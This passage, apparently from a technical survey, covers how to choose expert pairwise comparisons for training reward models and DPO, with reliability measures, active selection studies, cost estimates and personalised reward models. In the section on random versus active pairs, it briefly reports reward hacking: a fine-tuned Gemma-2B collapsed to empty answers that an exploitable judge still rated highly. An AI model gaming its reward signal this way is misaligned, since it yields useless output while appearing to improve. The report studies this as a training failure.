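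Bramley told Kimbell that a gap of 1.5 and 15 rounds seemed sensible, but asked whether adaptive selection was still worth it. A rough calculation supports his doubt. Measured by p(1 − p), a pair provides 0.22 units of information at a gap of 0.67, 0.15 at 1.5 and 0.07 at 2.5. If the true scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.9, which Bramley considers realistic, random pairs average about 0.12. A pair with a gap of 1.5 is then only a fifth more informative than the average random pair, and a pair with a gap of 2.5 is less informative.

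Adaptive selection saves a lot of work if quality varies more widely. Rangel-Smith and Lynch associate a standard deviation of 6.6 with expert judges. At that spread, random pairs average only 0.04 units of information because most of them have obvious answers. In Rangel-Smith and Lynch's simulations with high discrimination, adaptive selection could reach a given true reliability ten rounds sooner. But few comparative judgement studies report such a wide spread, and adaptive selection may have inflated the spread in those that do.

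### Correcting the scores afterwards

The GCSE scores were stretched partly because of how the researchers fitted them. Hamilton and Tawn refitted the data with several penalties, which pull extreme scores towards the average. The table gives the standard deviation of the scores under each method. The last column, which uses about 31 comparisons per essay, is the best guide to the true spread.

| Fitting method | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All data combined |
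|---|---|---|---|
| As originally reported | 4.65 | 1.77 | 1.52 |
| ε-adjustment, 0.3 | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| α-adjustment, 0.3 | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| α-adjustment, 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

The ε-adjustment, the default in a widely used program, moves each essay's number of wins slightly towards half of its comparisons. Under adaptive selection, a very good essay faces other good essays and wins only a little more than half of its comparisons, so the adjustment has little effect. The α-adjustment adds a tiny number of imaginary comparisons to every possible pair, with the wins split evenly. This includes the lopsided pairs that the selection rule avoided, so it pulls the top and bottom of the scale together. However, the setting that suits adaptive pairs shrinks the scores from random pairs too much.

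Hamilton and Tawn prefer to measure the stretching and subtract it. They treat the fitted scores as true, simulate 40 sessions with the same selection rule, and refit the scores each time. The average difference between the refitted and starting scores is their estimate of the bias. In simulations with 100 items and 20 rounds, the correction removed nearly all of the bias. They could not apply it to the GCSE data because the details of the selection algorithm were not available. A project that selects pairs adaptively should therefore keep the exact rule and code with the verdicts.

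### Split-half reliability and the number of comparisons

Split-half reliability is a more direct check. The analyst randomly divides the judges into two groups, fits scores to each group's verdicts, and correlates the two sets of scores. Kinnear and colleagues repeat this 100 times and take the median. The result underestimates the reliability of the full set of scores because each group provides only half the data. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2ρ/(1 + ρ), approximately corrects for this, so a correlation of ρ = 0.70 between the halves suggests a reliability of 0.82 for the whole.

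Kinnear and colleagues computed both measures for 101 comparative judgement sessions, most of them in education. Among sessions in which each item appeared in fewer than 52 comparisons, scale separation reliability averaged 0.92 with adaptive selection and 0.85 without it. They therefore based their guidance on the 64 sessions they knew to be non-adaptive. They recommend collecting ten times as many comparisons as items and aiming for a scale separation reliability of at least 0.8, rather than the usual 0.7. In 35 sessions, the reliability computed from half of the judges exceeded 0.8, and in 32 of those the results from the two halves correlated above 0.7.

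For new kinds of material, or items that may be hard to judge, Kinnear and colleagues advise also reporting split-half reliability and collecting twenty comparisons per item, so that each half still has ten. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) used simulations with 20 to 100 items and recommends, as a basic requirement, that each item appear in 41 comparisons, about twice as many as in Kinnear and colleagues' basic advice.

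Splitting the judges of an adaptive session into two halves is only a partial remedy. Each half's verdicts helped determine which pairs the other half saw, so the two sets of scores are not independent. Running two separate sessions, as in the International Baccalaureate test, avoids this but requires twice as much judging.

The company that now sells the adaptive software gives more relaxed advice. RM Compare's *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar* cites the meta-analysis in support of a baseline of about ten comparisons per item, with more only if reliability is below the target, which is 0.8 for important decisions. It contrasts this with an older rule of 26 to 37, but that rule counts how often each item appears. Ten comparisons for every item in the set means that each item appears twenty times, since a comparison involves two items. If ten were instead the number of appearances, judging would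 stop before the 12 to 15 rounds that Rangel-Smith and Lynch required, while the reliability figure is still likely to be inflated.

With 100 comparisons, the guideline from Kinnear and colleagues allows only ten items, which could be enough to rank a few finished systems. Training a reward model does not require a precise score for every item, because the model learns from many items together, but developers still need to measure how well it scores new work.

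### Testing a reward model on random pairs

None of these studies trained a reward model, so what follows about reward models is inference. If a reward model's own scores determine which pairs the experts see, it could exaggerate reward gaps in the same way. Shared weights probably limit the effect, because the score of an item that wins by chance cannot move far from the scores of similar items. Exaggerated gaps do no harm when a developer only picks the highest-scoring output. They matter in reinforcement learning, because tripling every gap has the same effect as tripling the optimisation strength β. In the GCSE study, the originally reported scores from adaptive pairs were about three times as spread out as those from the combined data.

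Accuracy on the adaptively chosen pairs is a poor test as well. A rule that selects close pairs produces an unusually hard set, on which even a good model will often be wrong. Projects that use different rules also can't compare their results. A better test uses pairs drawn at random from the kind of outputs the model will have to score. The project should set these pairs aside at the start and keep the items and verdicts out of training, pair selection and the decision to stop.

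Holding out comparisons uses a substantial part of a small budget. With 30 of 100 comparisons held out, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about eight percentage points. If the experts' verdicts are right only 82% of the time, as in the earlier calculation from GDPval, even a perfect model would have an expected accuracy of at most 82%.

The held-out pairs can also reveal exaggerated gaps. When the model gives an item a 95% probability of winning, the experts should choose it 95% of the time, apart from sampling error. If they choose it much less often, the developer can multiply all the gaps by the same factor below 1, chosen to fit the held-out verdicts. This leaves the order of the items and the measured accuracy unchanged.

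## Choosing which language-model answers to compare

The eye specialists and examiners compared images and essays that already existed. A developer training a language model can instead generate many answers to each question and ask experts about only a few pairs. Thirty answers to one question make 435 possible pairs. Three studies from 2026, none of which collected verdicts from experts, reach different conclusions about which pairs to choose. One favours pairs with a large predicted gap between the answers, another favours pairs where it is still unclear which answer is better, and the third finds that random pairs do as well as selected ones.

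Two of them train the language model directly on the comparisons, using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO makes the winner of each pair more probable relative to the loser, without a separate reward model. An answer's implicit reward is a constant times the log of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model. The loss is the same as for a Bradley–Terry reward model, with implicit rewards in place of that model's scores.

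### Pairs with a large predicted gap

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, built a system that works through about 60,000 questions in batches of 64:

1. Thirty open models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each answer the question.
2. An ensemble of 20 small networks scores every answer. The networks start from different random weights, so they tend to disagree where they have little data. Their average is the predicted reward. Their standard deviation, multiplied by 1 or 2, sets a range around it.
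3. A selection rule picks two of the 30 answers.
4. A judge decides which is better, and the ensemble trains on the verdicts collected so far.

Their two new rules, DeltaUCB and DRTS, favour large gaps but allow for errors in the predictions. Suppose the ensemble gives four answers these scores:

| Answer | Predicted reward | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
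| C | 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.5 |
| D | 0.6 | −0.6 to 1.8 |

The largest predicted gap is 1.8, between A and C. DeltaUCB instead picks the pair with the largest gap that the ranges allow, calculated by subtracting the bottom of one answer's range from the top of the other's. Here that pair is B and D, whose gap could be as large as 2.5 − (−0.6) = 3.1, although their predicted gap is only 0.9.

DRTS, or double reversed Thompson sampling, draws a random value from each answer's range and picks the answer with the highest value, which might be B. It then draws a second set of values and picks the answer with the lowest, which might be C. If both draws give the same answer, it repeats the second draw. Another run might pick A and D, so uncertain answers are sometimes chosen too.

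A language model, Qwen3-235B, rated each answer separately for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the answer with the higher average won. Melikidze and colleagues then used each set of comparisons to train a language model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, first on the average of four benchmarks and then on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models. The starting scores were 0.506 and 0.290.

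| Selection rule | Fine-tuned model | Reward model | Average rating of winner and loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | +0.046 | +0.278 | 4.5 and 3.6 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.312 | 4.8 and 2.0 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 | 4.7 and 2.1 |
| InfoMax: the most uncertain pair | +0.016 | +0.297 | 3.7 and 3.2 |
| DTS: two answers likely to be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 | 4.9 and 4.6 |
| DeltaQwen: a large model's answer beats a small one's | +0.137 | +0.100 | 4.5 and 2.9 |

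With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced a better fine-tuned model than 60,000 random pairs. The claim that the system needs only a sixth of the data is based on this result. The claim does not hold for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected comparisons to match the full dataset.

The reward-model gains are also less certain than they appear in the table. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, the average improvement was 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, about the same as for random pairs in the table. They had tried 12 settings for each rule that uses the ensemble and kept the one that scored best on RewardBench 2 itself, which may have inflated the original scores. The fine-tuning gains held up better, at 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB.

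Even the fine-tuning advantage depends on the training method. With SimPO, an alternative to DPO, random pairs gave an improvement of 0.166, compared with 0.181 for DRTS and 0.175 for DeltaUCB. Repeated SimPO runs had a standard deviation of 0.015, so these differences could be due to chance.

DeltaQwen, in the last row of the table, uses no judge. It pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and treats the larger model's answer as the better one. This produced the best fine-tuned model in the table. An expert's verdict adds little when the gap is so large that a developer can guess the winner. For the reward model, however, DeltaQwen did much worse than random pairs, perhaps because all its answers came from the same two models.

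### Pairs whose order is still unknown

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, instead consider questions with two answers each, and aim for a reward model that, with high probability, ranks the better answer first for every question after as few comparisons as possible. Only the sign of the reward gap between the two answers matters. Once the confidence interval for that gap lies entirely above or below zero, the pair's order is settled, and further verdicts on it are useful only for learning about other pairs.

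Let g be the estimated gap and D the distance from g to either end of its confidence interval. The interval runs from g − D to g + D. Zhao and Jun define the remaining uncertainty as the amount by which the interval must shrink to exclude zero:

remaining uncertainty = min(D − g, D + g) = D − |g|

Their practical rule chooses the pair for which this is largest. Suppose there are three candidates:

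| Pair | Estimated gap g | Distance D | Interval | D − \|g\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | −0.7 to 2.3 | 0.7 |

A rule based only on the width of the interval would choose pair 1, although the order of its two answers is already clear. D-optimal design also doesn't account for where the interval lies relative to zero. Uncertainty sampling would choose pair 2, and Zhao and Jun's rule would choose pair 3.

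In theory, Zhao and Jun's rule can need far fewer comparisons than a rule based on width. Take 100 pairs that share no features, 99 with a gap of 1 and one with a gap of 0.1. A rule based on width spreads its comparisons almost evenly, so every pair gets about as many as the hardest one needs. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, Zhao and Jun's formulas give 10,000 comparisons for that rule and 200 for theirs. But half of those 200 go to the pair with a gap of 0.1, where even the better answer would win only 52.5% of the time. If each verdict takes an hour, it is hard to justify spending a hundred hours to learn which of two almost equal answers is better.

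Zhao and Jun tested the rule on existing preferences from crowd workers, rather than specialists, in Anthropic's dataset on helpful and harmless answers. They kept a small language model's features fixed and trained only a linear scoring layer, requesting labels in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, their rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random selection and four other rules. D-optimal design did well early and then improved slowly, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up.

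They also used the reward models to pick the best of eight new answers to each of 1,000 questions. Two larger reward models, acting as judges, gave higher average scores to the answers picked with their rule than to those picked with any of the other five rules. Some of the confidence intervals for these differences included zero, and the difference from D-optimal design was among the smaller ones.

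Always choosing near ties, which had failed on the sushi data, also failed in one of their simulations. Of the 100 pairs in it, 40 had small gaps and differed mainly in the same feature. Uncertainty sampling kept choosing these pairs, provided little information about the other features, and settled the order of far fewer pairs than any other method. This simulation tested a more elaborate version of Zhao and Jun's method and used more than 10,000 labels. Liu and colleagues also note that researchers have not fully studied how well such approximations work when the reward model is a deep network rather than a linear layer.

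### When random pairs do as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) tests active selection in online DPO, where the model being trained generates the answers. The selection rule first keeps the questions with the most uncertain answers, measured by their average negative log-probability under the model. Among those, it chooses the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, rather than near ties.

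Oh and colleagues trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Six judges labelled the pairs: three reward models (one weak, one strong and one specialised in safety) and three versions of GPT-5. The researchers measured how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's, and whether accuracy on seven standard benchmarks changed.

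Active selection did not consistently improve on random selection, and it often did worse with GPT-5 judges. On general instructions judged by GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B beat its starting version in 54.7% of comparisons after training on random pairs and 49.0% after training on actively selected pairs. On harmlessness, judged by GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B won 85% of comparisons with random pairs and 66% with selected ones.

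Gemma-2B was the exception, as it sometimes collapsed during harmlessness training on random pairs. With the safety reward model as judge, its benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points over three runs on random pairs, but did not change on selected pairs. With the weak reward model, the loss was 12.4 points on random pairs and 0.4 on selected pairs. The standard deviations for random pairs were larger than the average losses, which suggests that only some runs collapsed. In one run, Gemma-2B ended up giving only empty answers, yet the judge still rated them above the starting model's answers more than 70% of the time.

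Active selection probably doesn't steady training in fragile cases as a general rule, although Oh and colleagues suggest that it may. In their full results, when Llama-3.2-3B learned to follow general instructions from the weak reward model's labels, it lost an average of 9.4 points with selected pairs and gained 1.1 with random pairs. With the strong reward model, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points under both methods. The more basic problem seems to be a judge whose preferences are easy to exploit, which choosing pairs differently doesn't fix.

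### Why the results differ

| Selection rule | Measure of success | Pool of answers | Source of labels | Result compared with random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRTS and DeltaUCB | Benchmark scores after training | 30 models of very different sizes | A language model | Better DPO training, little or no gain for reward models |
| Remaining uncertainty | Correct order on each pair | Two existing answers per question | Existing human preferences | More accurate reward models |
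| Uncertain questions, then large gaps | Win rate and benchmark accuracy | The model being trained | Reward models and GPT-5 | No consistent gain |

A verdict can improve a reward model without showing a language model clearly which way to change. In DPO, the trained model starts out identical to the reference model, so every pair has an implicit reward gap of zero. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) points out that each verdict therefore has the same weight in the first update, whatever the real difference in quality. If experts give 100 verdicts on pairs whose true rewards differ by 2, about 88 push the model towards the better answer and 12 push it away. If the true rewards are equal, about 50 push each way and cancel out. A reward model can still learn from those verdicts that the two answers deserve similar scores.

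This fits other evidence about DPO. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) argues that near ties produce updates that work against each other. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports that such pairs can destabilise DPO but are still useful for training the model to imitate one of the two answers. Its method starts with the clear pairs, applies the preference loss only to them, and uses imitation for the close ones. According to language-model judges, it outperformed DPO on all three benchmarks tested.

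Large reward gaps are not always best for DPO, however. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selected the hardest pairs, those with the smallest implicit reward gaps, and found that they trained both reward models and DPO models better than pairs selected for a large margin. The pairs came from datasets that were already labeled, so the method reduced the amount of training data but not the amount of annotation.

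A large gap also doesn't mean the winner is good. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) shows that if the comparisons contain no excellent answers, DPO has no direct signal to make such answers more likely. Requiring an even larger gap doesn't help. In the experiments of *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, raising the required difference in ratings from one point to five cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. The winners' average rating stayed near 6, while the losers' fell from 3.7 to 0.9. Few projects need an expert for comparisons this easy, such as a doctor choosing between a sound treatment plan and a terrible one.

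The pool of answers limits which pairs any rule can select. When Melikidze and colleagues restricted DRTS to answers from the 15 largest models, the improvement from DPO fell from 0.112 to 0.017. With only ten models, the five largest and the five smallest, it was 0.090. Oh and colleagues drew all their answers to a question from one model, so there were probably fewer large gaps between answers for a rule to select. An expert project that compares only outputs from the best available systems has a similar limitation.

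Labels from a language model also hide the main drawback of near ties, which is that experts may hesitate over them, disagree with each other, or change their minds. The judge in ActiveUltraFeedback rated each answer separately, without random sampling, so it would order the same two answers the same way every time, even if the difference in ratings was tiny and meaningless. It also took no longer over a close pair. The existing human labels in Zhao and Jun's test do contain noise from human judgment, but each pair had one fixed verdict, and the experiment did not count the time spent reaching it.

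The case for training a reward model on pairs with large gaps is therefore weak. Random pairs did about as well in the repeated runs, and Zhao and Jun's gains came from pairs whose order was uncertain. It would be reasonable to have a language model label the obvious pairs and experts label those it cannot order reliably, while keeping enough variety among the experts' pairs. None of these studies tested that arrangement with experts.

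### Designs for small budgets

Most of these experiments used thousands of comparisons. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, also tested a budget of 175. Like D-optimal design, theirs chooses the whole batch in advance, but it concentrates on what will change the trained model's behaviour. It minimises

tr(I Σ⁻¹)

where Σ records how well the chosen pairs cover each direction in the model's parameters, I records how strongly each direction affects what the model writes, and tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries. They proved that, with enough comparisons, the trained model's shortfall from the ideal one is at most a constant times this quantity divided by the number of comparisons. They also proved that no other way of learning from the same design can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

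Suppose there are two directions, the first nine times as important as the second, and each comparison informs only one of them. If a share w of the budget goes to the first direction, the quantity to minimise is 9/w + 1/(1 − w). An even split gives 18 + 2 = 20. Spending three quarters on the first direction gives 12 + 4 = 16, the lowest possible value. D-optimal design would split the budget evenly, because its criterion does not depend on how the developer will use the scores.

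In the test with 175 labels, Han and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the reward, so no person judged the answers. In the first version, they chose 175 questions from 1,000, each with one pair of answers. In the second, they took 175 questions with eight answers each and chose one of the 28 possible pairs for each. In both versions, their design gave a higher reward than the baseline for the same amount of change from the starting model. The baselines were weak, however, using the first 175 pairs in the list in the first version and arbitrary pairs of answers in the second.

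They compared their method with stronger alternatives in a simulation that followed their theory exactly. Its shortfall was 4 to 44% smaller than that of another design method and 58 to 61% smaller than that of an active method that chose one batch. Their other test with a real language model, on the Anthropic data, used at least 80,400 comparisons and GPT-4.1 as the final judge, so it offers little guidance for collecting comparisons when experts are scarce.

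*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) simulated Swiss tournaments among 100 items. The best method, Swiss InfoGain, recalculates p(1 − p) after each round and pairs the items for which it is highest. Its scores correlated better with the true values than scores from random pairs did, and slightly better than scores from comparing all 4,950 pairs, which had a correlation of about 0.96.

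How much judging this saves is unclear. The reported budget is around 550 comparisons in the main experiment, but the method's reported average in a later one is just under 2,500. That is either a ninth or half of all possible comparisons. Even at the lower figure, a project with 100 expert hours could rank only about 18 items with the same number of comparisons per item. The judges were also simulated from a formula, and real experts would have to work in several rounds.

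### Information per minute

Swiss InfoGain counts every comparison as equally costly, as do the other rules in this section. An expert's time is the real cost. A verdict on a near tie provides 0.25 units of information, compared with 0.105 for a gap of 2. Suppose that the clear pair takes 20 minutes and the near tie takes 60:

- near tie: 0.25 / 60 = 0.0042 units per minute
- gap of 2: 0.105 / 20 = 0.0053 units per minute

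In 100 hours, the expert could judge 100 near ties for a total of 25 units, or 300 clear pairs for 31.5, so clear pairs yield about a quarter more per minute. A near tie is worth choosing only if it takes less than 0.25/0.105 = 2.4 times as long as a clear pair.

| Gap of the clearer pair | Information | A near tie yields more per minute if it takes less than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 1.3 times as long |
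| 2 | 0.105 | 2.4 times as long |
| 3 | 0.045 | 5.5 times as long |

Whether a close pair is worth the extra time depends on how much of the expert's hour goes on reading. If both pairs take 40 minutes to read, and the expert then needs 20 minutes to decide on the near tie and 2 on the clear pair, the near tie takes 60 minutes in total and the clear pair 42. The near tie takes 1.4 times as long but yields about two thirds more information per minute. Close pairs are therefore more worthwhile for long legal or engineering documents than for items an expert can take in at a glance. The more experienced imaging technician took 2.7 times as long per pair of brain scans when sorting, perhaps partly because the pairs were closer.

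A project can measure this easily in a pilot by timing each comparison and plotting the times against the predicted gap. As with the retinal images, the calculation covers only one gap, so the project also needs to vary its pairs.

### Computing time and expert time

Active selection needs extra computation, and Oh and colleagues give this as a reason not to use it. On one H200 graphics processor, a cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with active selection, 20.2 times as long as the 9 seconds it took with random pairs.

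This ratio is misleading when experts supply the labels, because the difference is only 172 seconds. If the processor costs $4 an hour (an assumed price) and a cycle yields only one comparison, selection adds $0.19 per comparison. At GDPval's $86 for a first comparison, selection would pay for itself if it saved about one comparison in 450. For ordinary annotators who cost as little as $0.10 a pair, the same $0.19 could nearly triple the cost.

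Generating a large pool of answers is also cheap compared with the expert's fee. In ActiveUltraFeedback, writing the 30 answers and running the selection took about 37 processor-seconds per question, or $0.04 at the same price. Long professional documents would cost more, but the cost would have to rise about 2,000-fold to equal that fee.

Waiting is a more serious problem. An expert who sits idle for three minutes before each one-hour comparison loses about 5% of the working time, and a panel may have to wait for its slowest member before starting the next round. Choosing pairs in batches reduces the delay, and a design like that of Han and colleagues avoids it.

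Tuning can take even more expert time. Melikidze and colleagues could try 12 settings for each rule because a language model had already rated every answer. With experts, each setting would select different pairs and need its own verdicts, so 12 trials of 100 comparisons would take up to 1,200 hours. A small project has to fix its rule and settings in advance, perhaps after trying them out with a language model as judge. It can then check the result on the random test pairs it has set aside.

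## Scientists judging research ideas

Unlike the experiments on language-model answers, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected new verdicts from experts, and did so on a large scale. It asked scientists about ideas based on their own papers. The team used a language model to extract the central puzzle from each of 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, then had 26 models propose hypotheses about it. Each surveyed author rated five hypotheses from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and willingness to pursue them.

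The survey took 15 minutes on average. A comprehension test and a filter for careless answers left 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists. Bao and colleagues converted these ratings into comparisons and trained a reward model on them, so no scientist compared two hypotheses directly.

### Pairs within one scientist's ratings

Bao and colleagues paired hypotheses only within one scientist's ratings, so that differences in severity between scientists would cancel, as they did when eye specialists compared two images. Suppose a strict biologist gives two hypotheses 3 and 5 for novelty, and a lenient one gives two others 6 and 8. If hypotheses were paired across the two biologists, both of the lenient biologist's would beat both of the strict one's, perhaps only because of the leniency. Pairing within each biologist's ratings instead gives one comparison per biologist, each with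 a gap of two points. A general reluctance towards AI-generated ideas also cancels, because it lowers both ratings in a pair. Senior scientists, for example, were less willing to pursue any of the hypotheses, whatever quality they saw in them.

Pairing only hypotheses rated by the same scientist doesn't remove differences between scientists in their priorities or in how much of the scale they use. It also leaves no pairs that compare hypotheses about different papers. The test pairs had the same limitation, so the accuracies below don't show whether the model can rank hypotheses about different papers against each other.

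Five hypotheses make ten pairs, but Bao and colleagues used only the four consecutive ones (first with second, second with third, and so on). They reasoned that the other six follow from these, but that isn't always true. If three hypotheses have ratings of 7, 4 and 6, the consecutive pairs show that the first and third both beat the second, but not which of those two is better. When Bao and colleagues included all ten pairs, accuracy rose to nearly 90% on the training pairs and fell below 60% on new ones. They also dropped ties, because the model predicted better without them.

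The training loss for each remaining pair is

loss = −log σ(Δ − λm)

where Δ is the model's score for the preferred hypothesis minus its score for the other, m is the gap between the two ratings, and λ sets how much that gap counts. If a scientist rated the two hypotheses 8 and 5, then m = 3. With λ = 1, a score gap of 3 still gives a loss of 0.69, compared with 0.05 under the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, so training pushes the scores further apart. The best λ was 1 for biology and social science, 0.1 for chemistry and 0 for medicine.

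### How well the models predicted the ratings

Bao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an open language model, and tested it on ratings they had kept out of training. The table shows how often each model favoured the hypothesis the scientist had rated higher.

| Model | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology model, tested on biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Social science model, tested on social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |
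| Model for all four fields, tested on biology | 63% | 57% | 64% |
| Model for all four fields, tested on social science | 63% | 62% | 64% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a general reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, rating each hypothesis | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, comparing the two | 61% | 59% | 61% |

The three general reward models tested all had accuracies between 47% and 55%, close to guessing. Language models acting as judges did worse when they rated hypotheses one at a time, because they placed almost everything in the upper middle of the scale and often gave both hypotheses in a pair the same rating. Asking them to compare the two directly raised their accuracy to between 53% and 61%, but their answers changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

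Training on one field helped only where there were enough ratings. Chemistry made up 3% of the preprints, and the chemistry model scored 48% at predicting feasibility, compared with 59% for the model trained on all four fields.

### What it means to exceed reviewers' agreement

Each hypothesis normally had only one judge, the paper's author, so Bao and colleagues could not use the survey to measure how often two scientists agree. They took a benchmark from peer review instead, using reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. They paired papers within each conference and, when one paper's Reviewer 1 gave a higher score than the other's, checked whether the Reviewer 2 scores put the papers in the same order. They did 61.0% of the time, averaged over random choices of reviewer positions. The biology and social science models exceed that figure on all three qualities.

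A model can agree with a judge more often than another judge does, because the errors of both judges lower their agreement with each other. By the formula applied earlier to GDPval, judges who agree 61% of the time are each right about 73% of the time. A model that always picked the better paper would therefore agree with a judge on about 73% of pairs. So a model that averages out the errors of many judges could predict a judge's verdict better than a colleague does.

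But the benchmark puts the reviewers at a disadvantage. Reviewer 1 of one paper and Reviewer 1 of another are usually different people, so differences in severity add noise to the reviewers' comparisons. The model's test pairs exclude these differences. The effect could be large. If review scores are normally distributed, 61% agreement corresponds to a correlation of 0.34 between two reviewers' scores. If half of the remaining variance came from severity, reviewers who each scored both papers would agree about 67% of the time, which matches the models' accuracy in predicting probability ratings. The reviewers also judged whole papers, mostly in computer science, rather than short hypotheses in biology or social science. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their figure is below the upper limit of human agreement.

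High accuracy also doesn't show that the model's judgement is sound, because the model may have learned the raters' biases. Scientists rated hypotheses that resembled their own as more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel. The reward model's prompt included the scientist's own hypotheses, so the model could have learned to predict ratings partly from this resemblance. A fairer test would have several specialists rate the same hypotheses, then compare how well the model and a colleague predict each specialist's ranking.

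### A separate model for each researcher

Putting a scientist's own hypotheses in the prompt is a mild form of personalisation. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) went further in *TIGER* and trained a separate reward model for each researcher. Two PhD researchers each rated the same 2,000 ideas on a scale from −2 to 2. The ideas came from five language models, each answering 400 real requests for research ideas. At three minutes per idea, the average pace in the survey by Bao and colleagues, rating them all would take each researcher 100 hours.

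Gu and colleagues trained the models on 320 requests and used the other 80 to test whether each model predicted its own researcher best. They also trained models on ratings from three language models.

| Ratings to predict | Model trained on PhD 1 | Model trained on PhD 2 | Models trained on language models' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD 1's | 76.6% | 74.7% | 54.4% to 67.1% |
| PhD 2's | 74.6% | 80.0% | 45.8% to 62.0% |

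Each researcher's own model did better, by 1.9 points for PhD 1 and 5.3 for PhD 2. Gu and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these differences, but the intervals for similar comparisons between the language models extended about three points either way. If the intervals here are as wide, the advantage for PhD 1 could easily be chance. Gu and colleagues also used the 80 test requests to decide which version of each model to keep, which may have favoured the researcher's own model.

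More strikingly, each model predicted the other researcher's preferences well. The two researchers may agree on what makes a good idea, or the pairs may have been easy to judge. The language models that wrote the ideas ranged from the small Qwen3-8B to the far stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, so both researchers may simply have preferred the stronger models' ideas.

Gu and colleagues then used each reward model to train an idea generator. PhD 1 preferred the generator's ideas to GPT-4.1's in 19 of 30 pairs, and PhD 2 did so in 17 of 30. Choosing at random would give 19 or more about one time in ten. A better test of personalisation is whether researchers prefer ideas from their own generator to ideas from a colleague's, but only language models judged those comparisons.

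### Pooling experts with opposite priorities

A pooled model can fail badly when experts want different things. Suppose expert 1 cares mainly about novelty, expert 2 cares mainly about feasibility, and both compare three ideas equally often.

| Idea | Expert 1's score | Expert 2's score | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold but hard to test | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fairly new and fairly easy to test | 2 | 2 | 0.30 |
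| Familiar but easy to test | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Expert 1 prefers the middle idea to the bold one 27% of the time, and expert 2 does so 88% of the time. The average is 57.5%, which corresponds to a gap of log(0.575/0.425) = 0.30 in the Bradley–Terry model. The experts' opposite choices between the bold and familiar ideas cancel completely, so the pooled model scores those two equally, even though each expert places them 3 apart. The pooled model ranks the middle idea highest, although it is neither expert's first choice.

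Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, point out that a pooled model in effect assumes a single user who holds the average preference. That may be acceptable if the developer wants a compromise. Otherwise, the developer can ask experts about each quality separately, as Bao and colleagues did. Their models trained only on novelty ratings predicted feasibility correctly on 41 to 49% of test pairs, so the two qualities did differ. With a score for each, the developer can decide how much weight to give novelty instead of leaving that to whichever expert judges a pair.

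### Many experts or a few

How many experts a project needs depends on whose preferences it is meant to capture. As Liu and colleagues note in their survey, the target could be an average, the view of a subgroup, or a model of one person. Modelling one person requires that person's own judgements.

For a whole profession, Barreto and colleagues show mathematically why it is better to ask more people. They bound the difference between a model's loss on the collected comparisons and its loss across the whole population. Suppose m raters judge n pairs each. Let W be the variation in the loss between one rater's comparisons, and B the variation in average loss between raters. The main part of the bound grows with the square root of

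W/(mn) + B/m

With 100 comparisons, W = 1 and B = 0.2, the total is 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11 if two experts judge 50 pairs each, 0.03 if ten experts judge ten each, and 0.012 if a hundred experts judge one each. With only two experts, the total cannot fall below 0.10 however many pairs they judge, because two people may not be typical of their profession.

This calculation assumes that adding an expert uses none of the budget, but experts need recruiting and briefing, and some will drop out or answer carelessly. Bao and colleagues lost 22% of their participants for these reasons. If preparing an expert uses as much of the budget as c comparisons, then for a fixed budget the expression above is smallest when each expert judges about √(cW/B) pairs. With c = 1 and the same W and B, that is two pairs each from about 33 experts. If experts differ less, so that B = 0.04, it is five pairs each from about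 17. Several verdicts from each expert are also needed to detect anyone who is inconsistent or has unusual priorities.

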